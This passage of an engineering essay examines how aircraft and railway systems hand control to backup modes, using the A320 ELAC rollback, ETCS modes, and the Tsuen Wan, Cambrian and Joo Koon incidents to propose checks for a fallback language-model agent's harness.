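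After the return from L104 to L103+, the fleet flew as before in normal law but was less well protected in alternate law. It lost the limit on raising the nose in alternate law, which L104 had introduced, and some protections that L104 had kept working after certain failures.

Airbus's choice was still sensible. The fault in L104 could occur in ordinary flight with nothing else wrong, while the lost protections matter only if an aircraft is already in a degraded mode and the pilot then makes a mistake.

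Pilots also have to know which version they are flying. Airbus promised to amend the crews' documents within a month of each operator reporting the change. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, later specified the changes to the flight manual. It also allows later ELAC versions, so airlines don't have to stay on L103+.

#### Old software in a newer aircraft

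Returning to an earlier software version can be unsafe. Airbus describes the risk of installing a flight computer that predates the A320's upturned wingtips in an aircraft that has them. The old software lacks a function that reduces the load on the newer wing, so the wing can carry loads that nobody studied or tested. L103+ avoided this problem because Airbus had approved it for the aircraft concerned.

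A company that returns to an older language model would have to test it again in the current harness. The model may have worked well for months in the old harness, but new tools, longer records and wider permissions can make that experience a poor guide to how the model will perform now.

The A320 change happened on the ground, between flights. It is good evidence for keeping a known earlier version ready, but little evidence of whether that version could take over in the middle of a job.

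### What carries over to language models

Aircraft have a handful of control laws, and engineers can list what each one loses. A company can't write such a list for a weaker language model, because the model may do a task well in one wording and badly in another. It can write one for the harness, where permissions and functions are fixed. For the power-line job, the list might be:

| Mode | In control | What stops working |
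|---|---|---|
| Normal | Primary model | Nothing |
| Reduced | Fallback model | Remote switching, and any new clearance without an engineer's approval |
| Minimum | Harness only | Everything except the fixed warning and the call to an engineer |

The control room and the crew leader could then practise with each mode and learn from a single message which one had started. The message should include what they now have to do themselves, because a crew leader would learn as little from "reduced mode" alone as the crew of Air France 447 learned from "alternate law". It could read, "The backup can't check the pole number, so read it back to the control room."

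Practice matters more for the people who take over than for the fallback model. A pilot's skills fade between simulator sessions, and a reliable primary system gives people fewer chances to use them. An engineer who has to step in once a year has the same problem. A language model's abilities don't fade while it is on standby, though its provider may change or retire it.

Handover is also easier for aircraft computers because the new computer can measure height and attitude again many times a second, so it needs little of the old one's record. A fallback language model can check a switch position with a sensor, but it can't use one to find out what the primary model promised the crew leader.

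## How railways pass control to backup systems

A railway's backup can usually start by stopping the trains, whereas an aircraft's has to keep it flying. Signalling engineers have relied on this since the 1870s, when railways began to detect trains with track circuits. A small current runs through the rails and holds a relay closed. When a train arrives, its wheels divert the current, the relay opens, and the signal protecting that stretch turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery also opens the relay, so these faults stop trains too.

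An agent's harness can work the same way if permission to act expires unless renewed. In the power-line job, the harness could renew the agent's permission every ten seconds, and the remote switches would accept commands only while that permission is valid. If the harness or the network fails, the permission expires and the switches stay where they are.

### Moving again under restrictions

Stopped trains block the line, so a railway also needs rules for moving them before the signalling has recovered. The European Train Control System (ETCS) includes such rules. It normally sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel to a particular point, along with the speed limits on the way. A computer on the train applies the brakes if the driver goes past that point or exceeds a speed limit. The table shows the main modes and their default speeds, which each country can change.

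| Mode | When it applies | Who authorises movement | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Supervision | Normal running | The signalling system | Line speed |
| On Sight | The track ahead may be occupied | The signalling system, once the driver acknowledges the mode | 30 km/h |
| Staff Responsible | The system can't give a movement authority, for example because it doesn't have the train's position | The signaller, under written rules | 40 km/h |
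| Trip | The train has passed the end of its authority | Nobody, until the train has stopped | 0 |
| Isolation | The train's ETCS equipment is off | The signaller, under written rules | Set by those rules |

In Staff Responsible mode, the computer still enforces the speed limit, but the driver must make sure the track is clear. Low speed makes this possible. A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,400 metres to stop from 160 km/h, but only 88 metres from 40 km/h, and a driver can often see that far.

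For an agent, the equivalent of low speed is a limit on how much it can change between checks. After a switch, the harness could make the fallback wait after each command until a sensor or a person confirms the result.

### Voting computers and standbys

A railway interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. Many computer interlockings use two or three computers that do the same calculation at the same time. A system with two computers acts only if both results match, while a system with three acts if any two match, which is called two-out-of-three voting.

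The third computer mainly prevents unnecessary stops. Suppose each computer independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking down on a given day, and engineers repair any breakdown overnight. A pair stops the railway if either computer breaks down, which happens on about 0.2% of days. A group of three stops it only if at least two break down, which happens on about 0.0003% of days. Across 1,000 installations, that is about 730 stops a year for pairs and one for groups of three.

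Voting doesn't make a wrong command less likely. A pair of computers that stops when its outputs differ is safer than three computers that vote, as in Bishop's comparison of programs, and computers that all run the same faulty program can produce the same wrong answer.

Some interlockings therefore use diverse software. In ELEKTRA, which Alcatel developed in Austria, one program works out the commands and a separately written one checks them against safety rules. The second program doesn't have to run the railway, so it can be simpler. The harness rule against closing a switch while a crew holds a clearance is a similar check.

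A standby computer waits to take over from the primary and doesn't vote. A hot standby receives all the primary's data and can take over almost at once, but corrupted data can stop both computers. A warm standby receives less data, which gives it some protection from corruption, but it has to obtain or rebuild the rest before it can safely take over.

### The Tsuen Wan line collision

In the early hours of 18 March 2019, two trains without passengers collided outside Central station in Hong Kong. The rail operator, MTR, was running a drill with new signalling on the Tsuen Wan line, simulating the loss of two control computers, A and B, during the rush hour.

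Computer A was the primary and B its hot standby, which is the usual arrangement. MTR's contract also required a warm standby, C, to make the system more reliable and available, according to the Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021). C was at another station and had its own power supply, but ran the same software as A and B.

#### What the third computer was missing

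The software originally passed all data from A to B and from B to C, so corrupted data could have stopped all three. The contract required the supplier, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, to prevent this. In July 2017, the supplier changed the software to leave some data out of C's updates, which arrived every tenth of a second.

EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), from Hong Kong's railway safety regulator, lists six kinds of data that C no longer received. One was the record of conflict zones, which are areas such as crossovers where only one train may be at a time. When C took over, it had to rebuild this record from live trackside readings and fixed data about each zone. Because of a programming error, it never ran the routine for this, so it had no record of the crossover outside Central as a conflict zone.

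The report of MTR's own investigation panel, which is included in the Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019), gives the sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:34 am | Staff switch off A and then B. C takes over and cancels every route, and all the trains stop. |
| About 2:41:32 | The controllers have to restart the trains one at a time. One of them tells the train at Central's platform 2 to depart, and C sets its route towards Admiralty station. |
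| About 2:43:53 | A controller lifts a restriction on the order in which trains use the platforms, so that a waiting train can enter the empty platform 1. |
| About 2:44:01 | C sets conflicting routes and signals both trains to proceed. They collide on the crossover moments later. |

The incoming train was travelling at 19 km/h and the other at 31 km/h. The incoming train's driver used the emergency brake too late to prevent the collision. One driver had a grazed knee, and both went to hospital for checks.

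The trains had stopped as planned and were in a safe state when C took over. But C could leave that state even though its conflict-zone record was missing. Restarting the trains one at a time didn't help, because neither the controllers nor the drivers had any sign that the record was missing.

The handover lost the conflict-zone record, and no rule required C to have this record before taking control. C used the record both to set routes and to keep trains apart, so one omission disabled both functions. By protecting C from bad data in A and B, the supplier had created a new way for C to fail.

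#### Why testing missed it

According to the supplier's documents, C would not receive route requests, route authorities or the limits of trains' movement authorities. The documents did not mention conflict zones, so people planning tests from them had no reason to check whether C had rebuilt its record of those zones.

The supplier had also run many simulations of the shared software, but did not repeat them on C because C ran the same program. The simulations therefore did not test rebuilding the record, which only C had to do. Tests that give a fallback model only complete jobs have the same gap, because they don't test whether the model can take over a job partway through.

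From October 2018, the supplier tested whether C could take over and keep controlling the trains. However, a missing conflict zone has no effect until two trains need the same crossover at about the same time. The March drill used 34 trains, which made that more likely, but the panel concluded that two would have been enough.

After the accident, investigators ran the same software in simulators under the same conditions and reproduced the collision. Simulating those conditions beforehand could therefore have exposed the fault.

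MTR's independent safety assessor had also warned it about the software in general. The assessor reported weaknesses in October 2018, repeated concerns in February and March 2019, and considered the likelihood of an unsafe event unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills, because the assessor's job was only to judge whether the system was ready for passengers. Nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop the drills.

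MTR's panel attributed the accident to the supplier's software errors. EMSD agreed but said MTR should also have been more vigilant and relied less on the supplier, since C was not part of the supplier's standard design. A safety consultancy that EMSD hired also found that people had mistaken a slide presentation for permission to hold the drill. Both criticisms seem fair, because MTR had asked for an unusual backup and its own assessor had doubts about the process behind it.

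#### A simpler system at first

The supplier replaced the team responsible for the software and agreed to appoint an outside software assessor. MTR extended its own assessor's role to cover trials with trains and planned to improve its simulator in Hong Kong.

The biggest change was the government's 2021 plan to open the line with only A and B and consider C later. A third computer might prevent a long stoppage, but the line didn't need one to protect passengers, because a stopped railway is usually safe. Similarly, until a company has properly tested a fallback, it can respond to a cut-off by pausing any agent job that can safely wait.

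MTR put the new Tsuen Wan Line signalling system into service on 15 March 2026. The Standard's *MTR Tsuen Wan Line new signaling system starts March 15* reports that MTR kept the old system as a temporary backup. The Standard's *MTR completes Tsuen Wan Line new signalling system switch services unaffected* reports minor faults on the first day, when some trains stopped slightly out of position and some platform doors needed adjustment.

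### Lost speed limits on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines in Wales use ETCS without lineside signals, so drivers rely on a screen in the cab for their speed limits. In October 2017, seven temporary limits disappeared from the signalling system after a restart. All seven were meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the British rail investigators RAIB, describes a signalling computer's restart as a deliberate safety response. Shortly after 11 pm on 19 October, a train requested part of a movement authority that now belonged to another train. The computer, which issues movement authorities, restarted instead of trying to resolve the conflict. The three trains in the area received no new authorities until the signallers allowed normal running again at about 11:19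 pm.

The restart also cleared the temporary speed limits from the computer's memory. A second computer, which stored a copy, should have sent them back but did not, probably because its database was corrupted.

Before resuming service, the signallers had to check the limits by comparing their screen with a printed list. The screen still showed data from before the restart, so all seven limits appeared in green and matched the list. The button to resume service also became available, although the software should have kept it locked.

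Three trains ran over the affected line the next morning, and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 am, a fourth passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h without an accident, and its driver reported a fault with the display. If someone at a crossing can see 100 metres along the track, a train at 80 km/h gives them 4.5 seconds' warning, compared with 12 seconds at 30 km/h.

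#### One thread behind both the data and the check

The same part of the software, called a thread, sent the list of speed limits and kept the signallers' screen up to date. When that thread failed, the limits were lost and the screen stopped updating.

The designers knew that the second computer did not meet the required safety level by itself and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The specifications called for an accurate display but left out the requirement that its data take a different route from the upload. An engineering team in France wrote the software specification and another in Spain wrote the program. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't realise that the two routes had to be separate.

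A French high-speed line had already avoided the problem by accident. Its signallers had no screen for checking temporary limits, so the supplier moved the limits to memory that survives a restart. The supplier did not make this change on the Cambrian lines, because it thought the signallers' check was enough. The Cambrian safety documents relied on an assessment of the French system made before that change. A company that approves a fallback because another team uses it successfully could make the same mistake if that team has since changed its harness.

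#### Repair and remedies

Technicians tried more restarts, but these did not restore the limits. Meanwhile, signallers and drivers ran the trains using spoken and written instructions. Eventually the supplier's engineer had a technician delete the stored data and re-enter every limit by hand. A test train then ran slowly over the line while its driver confirmed that each limit appeared in the cab. Normal service resumed at 3:50 pm.

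The test train was a much better check than the signallers' screen because it showed what a driver would receive. For an agent, the equivalent is to check a restriction at the equipment it protects. If the control room has blocked switch 9, the harness can read the block's status from the switch's controller instead of from its own log.

The repair also destroyed some of the evidence because the technicians did not save the database or one of the event logs. As a result, RAIB could identify the corrupted database only as the probable cause. ORR (2021), the rail regulator, later listed the recommendation on preserving evidence as implemented. A harness should likewise copy its records before it restarts or clears anything.

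At first, staff had to re-enter the limits by hand and run a test train after every automatic restart. Later they restarted the system a second time, checked the limits, and confirmed them independently with a data logger. Maintenance staff also began checking daily that trains were receiving the limits. RAIB recommended a technical solution that would not depend on signallers. Stewart (2024), writing for the regulator, lists that recommendation as "closed" more than six years after the incident.

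### Old and new signalling at Joo Koon

On 15 November 2017, a train in Singapore ran into the back of another at Joo Koon station, injuring 37 people. Most of the line still used its old signalling, but its western extension used a new system from Thales. The new system surrounds each train with a protective "bubble" that other trains can't enter.

The Straits Times (2017) reports that the first train lost its bubble when it passed a trackside device at Clementi station. This part of the line used the old signalling, which didn't need the bubble, so the train travelled safely to the eastern end and back. It then switched to the new system at Pioneer, one stop before Joo Koon. Staff detected a problem, and the train continued under manual control. A second train, with 517 passengers, stopped 36 metres behind it, then moved forward and hit it.

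The system lost the bubble, and its requirements didn't include a way to handle the particular sequence of failures that removed it. Khaw (2018), in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, attributes those failures to complications from running two signalling systems on one line. A common fault is harder to identify, because the official accounts don't describe a second automatic safeguard that failed with the first, and the remaining protection was the driver of the second train.

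Neither that driver nor the control centre knew that a train could lose its bubble. Khaw (2018) explains in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* that a driver who knew this could have changed from automatic to restricted manual mode, or pressed the emergency stop to keep the train from moving.

Thales corrected the software and agreed to build a simulator in Singapore. As a precaution, the authorities also ran the extension separately until the rest of the line had changed to the new system.

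Thales was also involved in the Tsuen Wan project, but the two accidents had different causes. In Hong Kong, MTR had completely isolated the old signalling during the drill. Keeping an old system available as a backup, as MTR did in 2026, is therefore different from letting trains pass between old and new systems all day.

An agent that switches between models can lose information as the first train did. Suppose the primary's harness reads a list of blocked switches, while the fallback's harness doesn't use the list and instead checks with the control room before every command. If the fallback clears the list while cleaning up its records, this causes no problem until the primary takes over again and the list shows no blocked switches. The harness should therefore make the same completeness check in both directions, even if the primary was working perfectly before the switch to the fallback.

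### When people have to be the backup

In all three incidents, people were supposed to provide a layer of protection but had either the wrong information or too little time. The pilots of Air France 447 also had to take over suddenly, but they at least received a warning that something had failed, while the Cambrian signallers received false confirmation that everything was normal.

Two clues had pointed to the failed restart. After a normal restart, the speed limits on the Cambrian screen turned red, disappeared, and came back in green one by one. After the failed restart, they all came back in green at once, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this. An error message also appeared briefly in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and neither the training nor the manual explained such messages.

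Signallers also had little practice with restarts. The Cambrian computer restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year. If ten signallers shared the shifts, two at a time, each would have dealt with only about two restarts a year. Nearly all of those would have gone well, giving the signallers little reason to doubt the screen.

A rough calculation shows how much the system depended on that screen. Suppose the upload fails after 1 restart in 1,000, and a signaller with an accurate screen misses 1 failure in 100. With 11 restarts a year, trains would run without their limits about 13 times per billion hours. If the screen fails together with the upload, the figure rises to about 1,250. The target in the European rules for the main signalling equipment is about one dangerous failure per billion hours. On these invented figures, even an accurate screen would not have been enough to meet that target,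 and fewer restarts would have reduced the risk in either case.

The drivers were another possible safeguard. They were supposed to read about temporary limits in a weekly notice and report any that were missing from the cab display. RAIB suggests that staff trust the display so much that they may believe it over their memory of the notice. Similarly, an engineer who approves an agent's commands could approve a wrong one if the approval screen takes its information from the agent's own log, because everything on the screen would be consistent.

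On the Tsuen Wan line, the final route conflict appeared about eight seconds after the controller's last action. EMSD's consultants concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the controllers or drivers to do more. Adding a person to approve each train would not have helped unless that person had an independent view of the crossover.

Unusual services can also put passengers at risk. On 6 October 2019, MTR closed several Tsuen Wan line stations because of public unrest and ran a special short service between three others. EMSD's *Highlights of RB's work* reports that a train with 315 passengers hit a concrete buffer at the end of a special track it had been instructed to enter. The old signalling was still in use, so the faulty software in computer C was not involved.

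These cases can't show how dangerous degraded working is compared with normal running, because that requires the number of accidents and the number of hours in each state. If a railway spends 1% of its hours in degraded working but has 10% of its accidents during those hours, its accident rate is 11 times as high then as in normal running. A company that logs which model is in control can work out the same rate for its fallback if it also records how long each model runs.

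### Proving that the data is complete

Before a fallback model acts, the harness should confirm that the model has all the information people's safety depends on. A model that has received a record and reported that it is ready may still lack some of that information. Computer C was able to take control and run trains, but it lacked the one record that would have kept two of them apart.

The harness has to distinguish an empty list of crews from one that did not load. An empty list means no crews are on the line, which allows a switch to close, but a list that did not load should block every switch. If software represents both as a blank list, it will treat a failed handover as confirmation that no crews are on the line.

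A fixed list from another source makes this easier. Computer C had permanent data that identified each conflict zone, so a check could have required a live record for every zone in that data before any train moved. The check would not have needed data from A or B, so it would have preserved the protection against corrupted data.

For the power-line job, the checks might be:

| Information | Where the harness checks it | What happens if it is missing |
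|---|---|---|
| The position of every switch that can feed the section | Sensors at the switches | No remote switching |
| Clearances still in force | The control room's own register | Assume that every crew is still at work |
| Blocked switches, such as switch 9 | The switches' controllers | No remote switching |
| The last step the crew completed | The crew leader | Treat the line as live |

The sources in the middle column must be separate from the agent's log. If the control room's register and the log come from the same database, a fault in it could make both wrong in the same way, as happened on the Cambrian lines.

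A harness can also test a protection by making a request that it should refuse. After computer C took over, engineers could have asked it for two conflicting routes while the trains were still stopped. For the power line, the harness could send the switch controller a test-mode request to close a locked switch. If the controller would accept the request, the fallback shouldn't receive any control. The test can reveal a missing restriction even if every list looks complete.

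The checks should run while the system is still stopped, and ordinary software should enforce the result. A fallback can help find missing information, but it shouldn't decide whether its own record is complete.

### When stopping isn't safe

Even on a railway, stopping is not always safe. If a train catches fire in a long tunnel, driving out or to an emergency station is usually better than stopping where people would have to walk through smoke. Passengers who wait for hours in a hot train may also climb down onto the track.

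The Joo Koon collision shows another limit. The train that was hit was standing at a platform, and a stopped train is safe only if other trains stay away. Similarly, stopping the agent in the power-line job protects the crew only if nobody else can re-energise the line. The locks on the switches prevent this, and any other control room or agent that could feed the line also needs to be told that the crew is there.

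Some jobs can be stopped safely only between certain steps. Suppose an agent moves a customer's money with one command to withdraw it from the old account and another to deposit it in the new one. If the model is cut off between the two, the customer is left without the money. The harness can prepare both commands before it sends the first, then send the second itself if the model becomes unavailable. This is like holding a train at the last station before a tunnel until there is room for it to leave at the other end.

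If stopping would soon cause harm, as when the hospital's generator is running out of fuel, the fallback may have to act before all checks are complete. Even then, it should have only the permissions it needs to prevent that harm. A rule written in advance could allow it to ask an engineer to restore the hospital's power by another route, but forbid it to close a switch on the line where the crew is working.
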